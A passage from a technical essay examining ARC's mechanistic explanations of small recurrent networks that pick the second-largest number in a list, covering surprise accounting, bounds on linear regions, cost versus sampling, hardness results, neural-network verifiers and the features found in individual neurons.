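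The list of signs can also be shortened without changing the rest of the explanation. The argument uses the four output weights only through P and Q, so it needs two signs instead of four. Both a and d must be at most 1, but they can be negative, so leaving out their signs saves two more bits. The input weights only have to have opposite signs, since swapping the two neurons' labels changes nothing. That saves another bit and brings the total to 31.

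The sign and size conditions explain why the network is right in four regions, but more than two thirds of those 31 bits come from the two near-equalities, which concern the other two regions. Nearly all networks that satisfy the sign and size conditions would still make many more errors than M(2,2), because their boundaries would cross the yellow regions at the wrong angle.

### Whether 40 bits match the optimization

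ARC argues for a match on the grounds that training probably had to make the yellow coefficients almost equal. Its researchers are therefore "relatively comfortable" claiming a full understanding, but the argument covers only the 22 bits for the near-equalities.

The derivation confirms this part of the argument. A two-neuron network can be nearly perfect only if P and Q are positive, the input weights have opposite signs, and its boundary lies close to the diagonal on both sides. If the input weights had the same sign, for example, neither neuron would store anything for one sign of x₀, and the network's output would then depend on x₁ alone. Selecting for accuracy therefore selects for these features.

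The same derivation lets us estimate how rare such networks are. Suppose we draw all ten weights from standard Gaussians. The input weights have opposite signs half the time, P is positive half the time and so is Q, which accounts for 3 bits. To do at least as well as M(2,2), the network must also have slopes S₊ and S₋ whose distances from 1 add up to no more than about 2⁻¹⁰. On a plot of S₊ against S₋, the pairs that qualify form a small diamond with an area of 2⁻¹⁹. A rough numerical average over the weights gives a probability density of about 0.003 at the centre of that diamond, which adds about 8 bits. The total is

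3 + 19 + 8 = 30 bits,

or about one good network in a billion.

By this estimate, the 40-bit explanation is about 10 bits too long, and the trimmed 31-bit version is about right. The trimmed explanation therefore only just supports the claim of full understanding, and small changes in how we count could change this conclusion.

The estimate depends a good deal on the width of the Gaussian. The scale of the input and output weights doesn't affect accuracy, but the recurrent weights have to reach certain sizes. Drawing the recurrent weights with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1 makes good networks about a hundred times rarer and raises the estimate to around 37 bits. A slightly narrower distribution would raise it to 40.

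A bounded distribution can make the number meaningless. Rescaling doesn't change a or d. It multiplies one of the two cross weights by s₁/s₂ and the other by s₂/s₁, so their product bc doesn't change either. If every initial weight lies between −0.7 and 0.7, then a and d are below 1, so the two conditions for accuracy require b and c to be above 1, but bc can't exceed 0.49. No draw from this distribution gives a network as good as M(2,2), so the rarity of M(2,2) would be infinite and every explanation would pass the test. Training can still produce such a network, because it can move weights outside their initial range.

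ARC's upper limit on the optimization, the number of bits in the weights, doesn't depend on the initial distribution. For M(2,2) it is 320 bits, eight times the surprise. A limit that high can rule out a very long explanation, but it doesn't help decide between 30 and 40 bits.

The exact precision that training reached matters little. If the yellow coefficients had agreed to within 1 part in 2¹² instead, the explanation would have needed 2 more bits, one for each region. Good networks would also have been four times rarer, adding 2 bits to the optimization, so the gap between the two would have stayed the same.

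A researcher should be able to check these estimates by drawing random weights. For two-neuron networks with the required signs and sizes, the exact error rate takes only a few dozen operations to compute, so there would be no need to test each draw on thousands of lists. If one draw in a billion succeeds, a hundred billion draws would produce about a hundred good networks. If the 40-bit figure were correct, the same search would probably find none. Once the initial distribution is fixed, a researcher could therefore measure the bits of optimization for M(2,2) with an ordinary amount of computing.

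ARC calls its method "pretty 'brute force'" because it amounts to checking the regions one by one, after some work to reduce the number of checks. ARC accepts the result as a full understanding of M(2,2) but wouldn't accept the same approach for much deeper networks, where the number of regions grows too quickly.

### Weights that are always right

The analysis also shows how to build a network that makes no errors. ARC gives these weights, with the rows of each matrix in order:

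- Wʰⁱ = (+1, −1)
- Wʰʰ = ((−1, +1), (+1, −1))
- Wᵒʰ = ((+1, −1), (−1, +1))

Here a, b, c and d are all 1, and P and Q are both 2. The yellow region for positive x₀ consists of the lists with ax₀ < x₁ < bx₀, which becomes x₀ < x₁ < x₀, so no list satisfies it. The region for negative x₀ disappears in the same way, leaving only the four regions where the network is always right. The conditions for cancellation reduce to 0 = 0, so they hold for any positive P and Q.

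We can also see this directly from the arithmetic. The first step stores ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), and the second step subtracts one from the other, which recovers x₀. The final values are

u = ReLU(x₁ − x₀), v = ReLU(x₀ − x₁),

and Δ is 2(x₀ − x₁) for every list. Although the network uses ReLU four times, the difference between its logits is an ordinary linear function, and it always has the right sign.

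The trained network has the same arrangement of signs, but it reaches its accuracy by nearly cancelling two contributions rather than by removing the regions where they compete. Many more combinations of weights achieve cancellation, because it requires only two equations among a, b, c, d, P and Q to hold, while removing both regions requires four, one for each recurrent weight. To come within about 1 part in 2¹¹ of the handmade weights, training would have had to set four numbers to 11 bits of precision each. That is 44 bits in total, compared with 22 for cancellation, for much the same accuracy.

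## How the number of regions grows with depth, and what that costs

M(2,2) has only six regions, but ARC expects the number to grow exponentially with depth. For a much deeper network, an explanation built by checking every region would contain more bits of surprise than there are bits in the weights, and finding it would take far more computation than sampling. ARC doesn't work out the figures, but we can calculate most of them for M(16,10).

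### An upper bound

After t steps the network has received t numbers, so its hidden values depend on a point in t-dimensional space. If we fix which neurons were active at every earlier step, the sum entering each neuron at step t is a linear function of those t numbers. The neuron switches on or off where this sum is zero, which is a plane through the origin because the network has no biases. ("Plane" here includes lines in two dimensions and the equivalent flat surfaces in more than three.) So at step t, the d neurons give d planes through the origin that cut each region left by the earlier steps.

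Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the standard formula for counting the pieces. If m planes lie in general position in k-dimensional space, they divide it into

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,k)

pieces, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m planes. No other arrangement of m planes makes more.

Planes that all pass through the origin make fewer. To count their pieces, take one of the d planes as a wall. It divides the space into two halves that mirror each other. On a slice parallel to the wall, the remaining d − 1 planes are ordinary planes in t − 1 dimensions, so the formula applies to each half. A region is only part of the space, so the planes cannot cut it into more pieces than they cut the whole space into. Multiplying over all the steps gives a bound on the number of regions R:

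R ≤ ∏ₜ 2·[C(d−1,0) + … + C(d−1,t−1)], for t from 1 to n.

This is 2 × 4 = 8 for M(2,2), 2 × 8 × 14 = 224 for M(4,3), and about 10³³ for M(16,10).

M(2,2) has six regions instead of eight because the first step has already cut the plane along x₀ = 0. Within the half where x₀ is positive, two lines through the origin make three pieces, not four. We can use this at every later step too. Every region is a cone with its tip at the origin, so we can fix x₀ at 1 or −1 and count the regions among the other t − 1 numbers. The d planes no longer have to meet at one point, and the bound becomes

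R ≤ 2·∏ₜ [C(d,0) + … + C(d,t−1)], for t from 2 to n.

| Network | All on/off patterns, 2^(dn) | First bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(2,2) | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| M(4,3) | 4,096 | 224 | 110 |
| M(16,10) | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 1.1 × 10³³ | 4.4 × 10³¹ |

With 16 neurons, the tenth number in the list can multiply the number of regions by up to 50,643, and an eleventh could multiply it by up to 58,651. The maximum factor eventually reaches 2¹⁶, or 65,536, for each extra number. These are upper bounds, so they only show that the exponential growth ARC describes is possible.

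### Trained networks have far fewer regions

The bound assumes that every neuron's boundary passes through every existing region, which doesn't happen in practice. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions in trained networks by starting with the whole input space and adding one neuron at a time. Each time, they checked which existing regions the new neuron's boundary crossed and split those regions. The procedure gets slower in higher dimensions, so they counted along lines and across planes.

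One of their networks had three layers of 32 neurons, 96 in total, and learned to recognize handwritten digits. A line through its input space crossed about 96 regions on average, and this changed little during training. The researchers also trained a network of this size to memorize random labels for points in a plane, a task where extra regions should help. It started with about 4,608 regions (96²/2), and training increased that number by only a small factor. By the same reasoning as above, it could have had up to 529³, or about 148 million.

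Hanin and Rolnick explain this by how a neuron's input sum changes along a line through the input space. The neuron adds a boundary each time the sum crosses the threshold where it switches on. It can add many boundaries only if the sum rises and falls past that threshold many times, which requires large or carefully coordinated weights. Random initialization is unlikely to produce such weights, and training doesn't seem to produce them easily. Hanin and Rolnick estimate that a network with m neurons and k inputs typically has about mᵏ/k! regions regardless of its depth, roughly as many as a single layer of m neurons.

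M(16,10) uses its 16 neurons ten times, so we can treat it as having 160 neurons and 10 inputs. This gives an estimate of 160¹⁰/10!, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ regions. The estimate is too high because M(16,10) has no biases and its early steps depend on only part of the list.

We can correct for both by counting the regions the network would have if its boundaries stayed flat where they cross earlier ones. The standard formula counts the ways to choose at most k planes. Here we fix x₀ as before and count only choices with at most one plane from step 2, at most two from steps 2 and 3 together, and so on. Doubling the result for the two signs of x₀ gives 6 regions for M(2,2), 62 for M(4,3) and about 34 trillion for M(16,10).

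That is about 10¹⁸ times lower than the tighter bound. It is still only a guess, because Hanin and Rolnick's theorem excludes networks that reuse the same weights, as M(16,10) does at every step, and their measurements don't extend to ten dimensions. But the arguments against exhaustive analysis would hold even if the guess were a million times too high.

### More coincidences than the weights have bits

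ARC's upper limit on the optimization is the number of bits in the weights, which is 320 for M(2,2), 1,024 for M(4,3) and 13,824 for M(16,10). An explanation of M(16,10) that relies on 14,000 independent one-bit coincidences has more surprise than this limit allows, so it can't count as full understanding. With 34 trillion regions, a region-by-region check would pass the limit after covering less than a billionth of them.

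Surprise accounting counts each result as a separate coincidence until the explanation gives a reason to expect it. This applies even though the weights determine what happens in every region, so someone who knows all 13,824 bits can work out every result. The Boolean circuit with eight inputs is similar. It has 15 gates, each an AND or an OR, and 30 wires that may carry a NOT, so 45 yes-or-no choices specify it completely. Anyone with the circuit diagram can calculate the outputs, but checking every input still has a surprise of 256 bits, because the calculation gives no reason to expect all the outputs to be TRUE.

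If 45 choices lead to 256 favourable results, many of those results must share causes. In the circuit, the shared cause is that one half computes the opposite of the other. Likewise, if M(16,10) has 34 trillion regions and usually gives the right answer, each bit that training selected must account for results in billions of regions on average. Checking every case would confirm the results without identifying their shared causes.

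A check adds no surprise if its result follows from something the explanation has already counted, as with the four redundant comparisons in M(2,2). Many cases can therefore have a short explanation.

An ordinary program can read ten numbers in order and store the largest two so far. The second number is either above or below the first. Each of the eight later numbers is above both stored numbers, between them or below both. That makes 2 × 3⁸ = 13,122 possible histories, nearly the number of bits in M(16,10)'s weights. Nobody needs to check these histories one at a time, because if the program has the right two numbers before a step, three cases show that it has the right two afterwards, and the same three cases cover every later step. M(16,10) also applies the same weights at every step, so it might have a similar explanation, but its weights don't implement the program exactly, and the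 errors can build up from step to step.

ARC's explanation of M(2,2) has 40 bits of surprise for six regions, or about 7 bits per region. At that rate, an exhaustive explanation of M(4,3) would have between 400 and 750 bits, depending on whether the network has 62 regions or 110. This is below the ceiling of 1,024 bits, but it could still be too long. The estimates for M(2,2) put its actual optimization at only about a tenth of its ceiling. If the same proportion holds for M(4,3), training did about 100 bits of optimization, and the exhaustive explanation is several times too long. ARC also judges that a fully brute-force explanation would be inadequate for this network.

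### The cost compared with sampling

Suppose we want to estimate the accuracy of M(16,10) with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. With a true accuracy of 95.3%, sampling needs

0.953 × 0.047 / 0.001² ≈ 45,000 runs.

Each run takes 2,880 multiplications, so this takes about 129 million in total, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. The total doesn't depend on the number of regions.

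An exhaustive analysis has to find the formula for the ten logits in every region. Even if we already have formulas for the 16 final hidden values, combining them takes up to 10 × 16 × 10 = 1,600 multiplications per region. With the compute used for 45,000 runs, we could therefore write down the formulas for about 80,000 regions, without measuring how likely any of them is.

With 34 trillion regions, the formulas alone would take about 5 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, roughly 400 million times as many as sampling. A machine that does 10¹⁴ multiplications per second would need about nine minutes. So an exhaustive analysis might be feasible if the lower estimate is right and we could measure the regions with little computation. At the upper bound of 4.4 × 10³¹ regions, the same machine would need more than 20 trillion years.

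Given enough computation, the exhaustive analysis would beat sampling, because it ends with no error apart from rounding, while sampling error never reaches zero. But with the same 5 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, sampling would have a standard error of about 0.000005 percentage points. These figures support ARC's claim that exhaustive analysis can't match sampling at reasonable budgets.

If a mechanistic estimate checks only the largest regions, it has to assume a default accuracy for the rest, such as the 10% of a blind guess. If the network is about 95% accurate in the skipped regions, the estimate is off by about 0.85 times their total probability. To get the error down to 0.1 percentage points, the checked regions would have to cover nearly 99.9% of all lists. Nobody has shown that 80,000 regions of M(16,10) cover close to that much.

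As lists get longer, the upper bound on the number of regions grows much faster than the computation needed for a run. Going from ten numbers to eleven increases the computation by 10% but multiplies the upper bound by more than 50,000.

### Measuring a region

To get an accuracy from the formulas, we also need the probability that a random list falls in the part of each region where the network answers correctly. For M(2,2), this probability was an angle divided by a full circle. A manageable formula still exists in three dimensions, but usually not in ten.

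Even simple regions can be hard to measure exactly. For example, a region may be defined only by comparisons between numbers in the list, such as x₀ > x₃ and x₃ > x₇. Because the numbers are independent and have the same distribution, all orderings are equally likely, so the region's probability is the fraction of the 10! = 3,628,800 orderings that satisfy the comparisons. Counting such orderings for lists of any length is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the ways to make a Boolean formula true. Computer scientists don't expect a fast general method to exist.

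A computer can go through all the orderings of ten numbers, but doing the same for trillions of regions would take a great deal of computation. The boundaries of M(16,10)'s regions also depend on its weights, not just on which number is larger. One could estimate each region's probability from random points, but the calculation was supposed to avoid sampling.

### How hard the general problem is

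*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that no method, even one that avoids going through all the cases, can quickly count the regions or confirm a property for every network unless widely held conjectures in computer science are false.

They start by distinguishing six definitions of a linear region that researchers use, because the definitions give different counts. Some, including the one used here, depend on which neurons are active. Others depend only on the function the network computes, so neighbouring regions with the same formula count as one. For example, the handmade version of M(2,2) has four regions by the first kind of definition but one by the second, because the difference between its logits is 2(x₀ − x₁) everywhere.

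Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in the counting class #P. The proof uses a network whose regions correspond exactly to the pieces into which a set of planes divides space. Counting those pieces was already known to be #P-hard.

For networks with two hidden layers, it is already hard to tell whether the function has more than one linear piece. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by turning any Boolean formula into a network. The network's output is positive near each combination of inputs that makes the formula TRUE, and zero everywhere else. If no combination works, the output is zero for every input and the function has only one piece. A fast way to detect a second piece would therefore quickly determine whether a Boolean formula can be TRUE. That problem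 is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for such problems.

With three or more hidden layers, even a rough count of the regions is hard to compute. Under the definitions based on the function, no fast method can estimate the count to within a factor of 2ᵏ for every network with k inputs, again assuming that no fast method solves NP-complete problems.

The same construction shows that it is hard to prove two networks with at least two hidden layers compute the same function. This matters for anyone who simplifies a network and wants to show that the simpler version is exactly equivalent. Leaving out biases doesn't remove the difficulty. Stargalla and colleagues cite a proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with one hidden layer and no biases ever has a positive output.

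If the conjectures hold, these results rule out a fast method that works for every network. They describe how the work grows with size for the hardest networks of each size, so they don't show that M(16,10) in particular is hard to analyze. Its weights might have a structure that makes it easier. It also has only ten inputs, so a method whose running time grew like 2ᵏ for k inputs would need just 1,024 times some basic amount of work.

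### What exact verifiers can do

Software tools already prove properties of networks hundreds of thousands of times larger than M(16,10). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 such tools performed on networks with between about 100 and 138 million weights. The main part of the competition had 3,373 questions, with an average time limit of a little over two minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

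These tools avoid listing all the regions. They take a set of inputs and calculate a range that must contain the network's output for every input in the set. If the range is narrow enough to answer the question, one calculation has covered every region in the set. Otherwise the tool splits the problem, for instance by treating a neuron's active and inactive cases separately, and calculates a new range for each part. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, calculated ranges without any splitting and produced 544 proofs, so many of these questions can be answered without going through cases. The winner's much higher total came from tighter ranges as well as splitting.

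The questions are also narrower than asking how accurate a network is. A typical question is whether changing each pixel of a correctly classified image by up to 1/255 of its full range could change the network's answer. This involves only a tiny part of the input space. A network's architecture, as well as its size, can make such questions difficult. The organizers of one set of questions used image classifiers based on transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and reduced them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify.

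Rounding limits how exact a tool's answer is, even when the tool considers every case. The proofs usually assume perfect arithmetic, but computers round, so an input very close to a boundary can be a counterexample on one machine and not on another. Under a new rule described by Ladner and colleagues, a tool gets credit for a counterexample that holds only when the outputs are allowed an error of 0.0001, but that counterexample doesn't count as refuting another tool's proof. M(2,2)'s errors are all close to a boundary, so a verifier could run into this problem even with ten weights.

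M(16,10)'s errors are much easier to find. A verifier could show almost immediately that the network isn't right on every list, because it gets about one random list in 21 wrong. To find the accuracy of 95.3%, the verifier would have to divide the input space into parts where the network is always right or always wrong, then add up the probabilities of the parts where it is right. Some parts could contain many regions, so there could be fewer parts than regions. But the verifier would still have to find enough parts to cover nearly all lists, and calculate the probability of each in ten dimensions.

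## The 32-parameter network: using symmetry to make fewer checks

M(4,3) has to find the middle one of three numbers, and is right on 98.5% of lists. It is small enough for a computer to check every region, but ARC doesn't think that would explain the network adequately. ARC analysed it in broadly the same way as M(2,2), but used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the computation and the surprise.

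### Measuring a cone

With three numbers in the list, each linear region is a cone with flat sides in three-dimensional space. As with the wedges of M(2,2), a cone's probability is the share of directions that lie inside it. Draw a sphere of radius 1 around the origin. The cone cuts a patch out of its surface, and the whole surface has area 4π, so

probability = (area of the patch)/(4π).

The patch is a spherical polygon. Its sides are arcs of great circles, which are circles like the equator that divide the sphere in half. On flat paper, the angles of a polygon with k sides add up to (k − 2)π. On a sphere they add up to more, and when the radius is 1 the excess equals the area. A cone whose patch has corner angles θ₁, …, θₖ therefore has

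probability = (θ₁ + … + θₖ − (k − 2)π)/(4π).

Each corner angle is the angle between two neighbouring sides of the cone. If the points inside the cone satisfy n·x > 0 for one side and m·x > 0 for the next, where n and m are lists of three coefficients, then

cos θ = −(n·m)/(|n||m|).

For example, the cone x₀ > x₁ > x₂ > 0 has the three conditions x₀ − x₁ > 0, x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₂ > 0, with coefficients (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 1). The formula gives angles of 60°, 45° and 90°, which add up to 195°, 15° more than in a flat triangle. Since 4π is 720° in the same units, the probability is 15/720, or 1/48. A direct calculation gives the same result, because all three numbers are positive with probability 1/8 and, given that, they are in this order with probability 1/6.

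Now suppose that in this cone a network gives the right answer (the second position) only when x₁ > 1.1x₂, where 1.1 is a made-up value. The second list of coefficients becomes (0, 1, −1.1), and the angles become about 61.6°, 42.3° and 90°. The excess falls to 13.87°, and the probability falls from 2.083% for the whole cone to 1.927%. The misplaced boundary therefore lowers the network's accuracy by 0.157 percentage points.

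We can compute the whole network's accuracy by splitting every region according to the six possible orders of the three numbers. Each order has one correct position, and the network chooses it wherever that position's logit is the largest. These conditions are linear within a region, so they define another cone. The accuracy is the sum of these cones' probabilities, though no method this simple works for lists of ten numbers.

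### Why ARC wanted fewer checks

M(4,3) probably has between 62 regions (the estimate with flat boundaries) and 110 (the tighter of the two upper bounds). That makes at most 372 to 660 cones to measure, many of which will be empty. If each cone takes about 200 arithmetic operations, which is a guess, the total is between 74,000 and 132,000 operations. One run of the network takes 72 multiplications, so the exhaustive calculation takes about as much computation as 1,000 to 1,800 runs. Its result is exact, whereas a sampling estimate from that many runs has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points.

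Exhaustive analysis may well beat sampling on M(4,3) for anyone who can do a couple of thousand runs. The stronger objection to exhaustive analysis is the number of bits involved.

The weights of M(4,3) don't have to be as precise as those of M(2,2). The right answer changes at three planes, x₀ = x₁, x₁ = x₂ and x₀ = x₂. If the network's boundaries were planes tilted from these by a small angle α, each would create two wedges of errors with a combined probability of α/π. The three boundaries together would give the observed error rate of 1.5% if α were about 0.016 radians, or 0.9°. A tilt that small requires the coefficients of the two tied numbers to agree to within about 3%, or 1 part in 32. Checking this adds 5 bits of surprise, compared with 11 bits for each near-equality in M(2,2).

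At 5 bits of precision instead of 11, ARC's count for M(2,2) would have been 28 bits for six regions. At the same number of bits per region, an exhaustive explanation of M(4,3) would take about 290 to 510 bits, less than the 400 to 750 estimated earlier from M(2,2)'s full precision.

The amount of optimization is probably much smaller. Rescaling fixes the sizes of the four input weights. Only the differences between logits matter, which reduces the twelve output weights to eight numbers, and their overall scale doesn't affect the answer, which leaves seven. With the 16 recurrent weights, training could usefully adjust 23 numbers. Setting every one of them to within 1 part in 32 would take about 115 bits of optimization. This is close to the 100 bits suggested by the comparison with M(2,2), though both figures are rough.

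### Letting one region stand for another

*Symmetries of Neural Networks* describes the exact symmetry that comes from reordering a network's hidden neurons. This symmetry doesn't reduce the number of checks, because it relates one set of weights to another rather than two regions of the same network.

A symmetry saves checks if it also involves the inputs. Suppose we reverse the sign of every number in M(2,2)'s list. If a = d, b = c and P = Q, the two neurons swap values and Δ changes sign, as it should, because the smaller number becomes the larger one. Each of the three regions with positive x₀ then has a mirror image with negative x₀ where the network is equally accurate, so three checks are enough for all six regions.

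The handmade version of M(2,2) has this symmetry exactly. In a trained network the equalities would hold only approximately, so anyone relying on them has to check them. That isn't worthwhile in M(2,2), because the symmetry would save one near-equality of 11 bits, while checking a = d, b = c and P = Q to the same precision would add 33 bits.

A symmetry becomes more useful as the number of regions grows, because we check it once in the weights and then use it for every region it applies to. Once the symmetry explains why two regions behave alike, the result in the second region adds no surprise.

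ARC's post doesn't say which symmetries M(4,3) has, but the task suggests one. When every number in a list of three changes sign, the middle number stays in the middle, so the right answer stays the same. A network would respect this if its neurons came in two pairs with the following properties:

- the neurons in each pair have opposite input weights,
- exchanging the neurons within both pairs leaves the recurrent weights unchanged, which requires eight equalities,
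- both neurons in a pair contribute equally to each difference between logits, which requires four more.

Checking these twelve equalities to within 1 part in 32 would add 60 bits, but it would halve the number of regions to check, reducing the 290 to 510 bits to between 145 and 255. The new total would be about 205 to 315 bits, still around two or three times the estimated optimization. By these figures, one mirror symmetry wouldn't be enough for full understanding. ARC says it used "various" symmetries.

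### The error from an imperfect symmetry

If two regions are only approximately mirror images, treating them as identical introduces an error. In the earlier cone, the network's boundary is x₁ = 1.1x₂. Suppose the boundary in its mirror image is x₁ = 1.12x₂. Mistakes then account for 0.157 percentage points in the first cone and 0.185 in the second, so doubling the first figure to cover both gives an error of about 0.03 points. If 30 pairs all deviated this much in the same direction, the estimate would be off by almost a percentage point, or typically by around 0.16 points if the directions were unrelated.

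A better way to use the symmetry is to average the two boundaries first, measure a cone with the resulting boundary, x₁ = 1.11x₂, and double that measurement. This estimate is off by only 0.0002 points, because the extra mistakes in one cone almost exactly offset the missing ones in the other. The same method works for a whole network. We average each pair of matching weights, then analyse half the regions of the resulting symmetric network. Averaging takes very little computation, and when the deviations from symmetry are small, the error usually shrinks with the square of the deviation.

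Averaging the two boundaries fails when they lie on opposite sides of the correct one. If they are x₁ = 0.99x₂ and x₁ = 1.01x₂, their average is the correct boundary, x₁ = x₂, so the estimate predicts no mistakes, even though the two cones together lower the network's accuracy by about 0.03 points. Averaging can therefore make a network look more accurate than it is, especially one that is already nearly perfect.

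### ARC's two estimates

ARC's detailed analysis is in two sets of working notes, *Symmetric RNNs* by George Robinson and *Heuristic explanations for 2nd argmax models* by Jacob Hilton. Hilton's notes give two mechanistic estimates of M(4,3)'s accuracy, which take different amounts of computation because they use different approximate symmetries. Using more symmetries should leave fewer cases to calculate, but the estimate then ignores more deviations from exact symmetry.

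ARC judged both estimates by surprise accounting and by mean squared error versus compute. It concluded that it could "roughly match" sampling on the second measure. The post gives no error figures, but we can calculate what an estimate has to achieve to match sampling on the original network.

| Number of runs | Multiplications | Standard error of sampling, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,200 | 1.2 |
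| 1,000 | 72,000 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 720,000 | 0.12 |

This result is weaker than the one for M(2,2), where the deduction easily beat sampling, partly because M(4,3) fails more often. Simply estimating the accuracy as 100% was as good as sampling about 13,000 runs for M(2,2). For M(4,3), that estimate is off by 1.5 percentage points and only as good as sampling 66 runs. To compete with sampling on M(4,3), a deduction has to account for how often the network fails as well as why it mostly succeeds.

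ARC added noise to M(4,3)'s weights and averaged the squared error over the noisy versions, so that a lucky guess about one network wouldn't count. The noise makes a method based on symmetry harder to apply, because the noisy network is much less symmetric than the trained one. If two matching weights differ by 1% and independent noise changes each by about 5%, they will typically end up differing by around 7%. But the noise also makes sampling less precise if it lowers the accuracy. At 90% accuracy, a thousand runs have a standard error of 0.95 percentage points instead of 0.38. The comparison between the two methods could therefore depend on how much noise ARC added.

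ARC said in January 2026 that, by the standard of surprise accounting, it "more-or-less" has a full understanding of M(4,3), "although this is less clear" than its ability to match sampling. Judging by the rough figures above, this may be hard to settle because the optimization could be anywhere around 100 bits, and an explanation's score depends on how many symmetries it uses and how precisely it has to check them.

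After corresponding with Michael Sklar, ARC also used the analysis to build an improved network by hand. It reaches 99.99% accuracy, making about 1/150 as many mistakes as the trained network. If training reached that accuracy by reducing the tilt of the same boundaries, each near-equality would have to be 150 times closer, which takes about 7 more bits. The handmade network doesn't test whether ARC can account for the trained network's errors, since it makes almost none of them.

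## The 432-parameter network: parts understood, accuracy unexplained

M(16,10) has 16 hidden neurons and correctly identifies the second-largest of ten numbers on 95.3% of lists. It probably has trillions of linear regions, far too many to check one by one with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC therefore looked for features, which are quantities that particular neurons represent as the network processes the list. It found clear features in five neurons, numbered 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7.

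### Two neurons that hold the largest number so far

After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14 neurons, and the weights between the two are close to +1 or −1. If N₂ and N₄ are their current values, the next number x changes them to approximately

new N₂ = ReLU(N₂ + N₄),

new N₄ = ReLU(x − N₂ − N₄).

The sum N₂ + N₄ is the running maximum, meaning the largest number so far, or 0 if all the numbers so far are negative. The proof uses the identity

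ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b.

If a is larger than b, both sides equal a − b, and otherwise both are 0.

Suppose N₂ + N₄ equals the running maximum m before a step. Since m is never negative, N₂ becomes m. N₄ becomes ReLU(x − m), which is max(x, m) − m. The new values add up to max(x, m), the running maximum after the step. Both neurons start at 0, so their sum is correct before any number arrives and, by induction, after every step.

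Neuron 2 therefore holds the running maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. With exact weights, the list 0.5, −1, 2, 1 gives these values:

| Number read | N₂ | N₄ | N₂ + N₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

### The largest of all but one

Neurons 6 and 7 take their inputs almost entirely from neurons 2 and 4 and from the latest number:

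new N₆ = ReLU(N₂ − x),

new N₇ = ReLU(N₂ + N₄ − x).

By the same identity, N₇ becomes the running maximum (including x) minus x. N₆ uses the older maximum stored in neuron 2, which leaves out the number just before x. So N₆ + x is the largest of all the numbers except the one just before x.

Neuron 1 combines all four:

new N₁ = ReLU(N₂ + N₄ + N₆ − N₇ − x).

In the old values on the right, N₆ and N₇ both have the previous number subtracted, so it cancels in N₆ − N₇. The running maximum contained in N₇ cancels against N₂ + N₄. This leaves the maximum that neuron 6 was tracking, which excludes one number. Once x has arrived, that number is two places before x, and N₁ + x is the largest of all the others.

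ARC calls these "leave-one-out" maxima, and they help find the second-largest number. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and then the second-largest takes its place. At the end of the list 0.5, −1, 2, 1, neurons 7, 6 and 1 hold 1, 0 and 1. Adding back the last number, 1, gives a maximum of 2 for the whole list, 1 without the third number and 2 without the second. Leaving out the third number lowers the maximum, so the third number is the largest and the second-largest is 1.

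Five input weights and 80 recurrent weights feed these five neurons, so the description covers 85 of the network's 432 weights. This part is easy to read because 69 of the 80 recurrent weights would be zero in an exact version. Another 187 weights feed the other eleven neurons, and the remaining 160 turn the final hidden values into logits.

### Why the handmade network doesn't explain the trained one

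ARC extended the idea to build its handmade network, which has 22 hidden neurons. For each number in a list of ten, the network computes the maximum of the other nine. It reaches 99% accuracy.

Forming the maxima doesn't require that many neurons. We can repeat the rule for neuron 1, each time replacing N₆ with the most recently built feature. Each added neuron then leaves out a number one place further back. Neuron 2 already leaves out the latest number, so twelve neurons would be enough, the five known ones and seven more.

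But the maxima don't determine the answer. The lists 1, 0.5, 2, −1 and 0.5, 1, 2, −1 have the same four leave-one-out maxima and the same last number, yet the second-largest number is first in one list and second in the other. The maxima are enough to find the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest, but not the position of the second-largest, which the network has to output. A network needs another mechanism for this, which may be why the handmade one has more than twelve neurons.

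The maxima also include 0, so they can't represent a second-largest number that is negative. The second-largest of ten Gaussian numbers is negative when at most one of them is positive, which has probability 11/1,024, or about 1.1%. This is close to the handmade network's error rate, although that may be a coincidence. The trained network gets 4.7% of lists wrong, so even if it had the same limitation, most of its errors would have another cause.

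Most of the eleven remaining neurons in the trained network have few weights near zero. This rules out the kind of argument that worked for neurons 2 and 4, where we could ignore nearly everything else. ARC also hasn't matched most of the trained neurons with neurons in the handmade network. Using the handmade network's 99% accuracy as an estimate for the trained network would give an error of 3.7 percentage points, about as good as an estimate from 33 random runs.

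Even for the five neurons with clear features, the description is approximate. If the weights that carry N₂ and N₄ into neuron 2 were 0.98 instead of 1, the stored maximum would shrink by 2% each time a smaller number arrived. A maximum that arrived first would lose about 17% over the next nine steps. The largest of ten Gaussian numbers averages about 1.54, so the loss would be about 0.26, roughly half the average gap between the largest and second-largest. This example is made up, but it shows how a small error can grow large enough to affect the answer. ARC hasn't accounted for such errors, and reports that they become more significant in the more complex neurons.

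### What readers of ARC's post found

At least two readers of the post took up the network. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the input each receives from the hidden neurons is approximately

a(δ) × (running maximum) + b(δ) × max(running second maximum, 0),

where δ is the time since the maximum arrived, and a and b are coefficients that differ between neurons.

This is consistent with ARC's features. For example, neuron 6 receives N₂, the maximum of everything but the latest number. If the latest number is the largest, N₂ is the second maximum, so a is 0 and b is 1. Otherwise N₂ is the running maximum, so a is 1 and b is 0. With the reader's formula, neuron 8 also has a known description.

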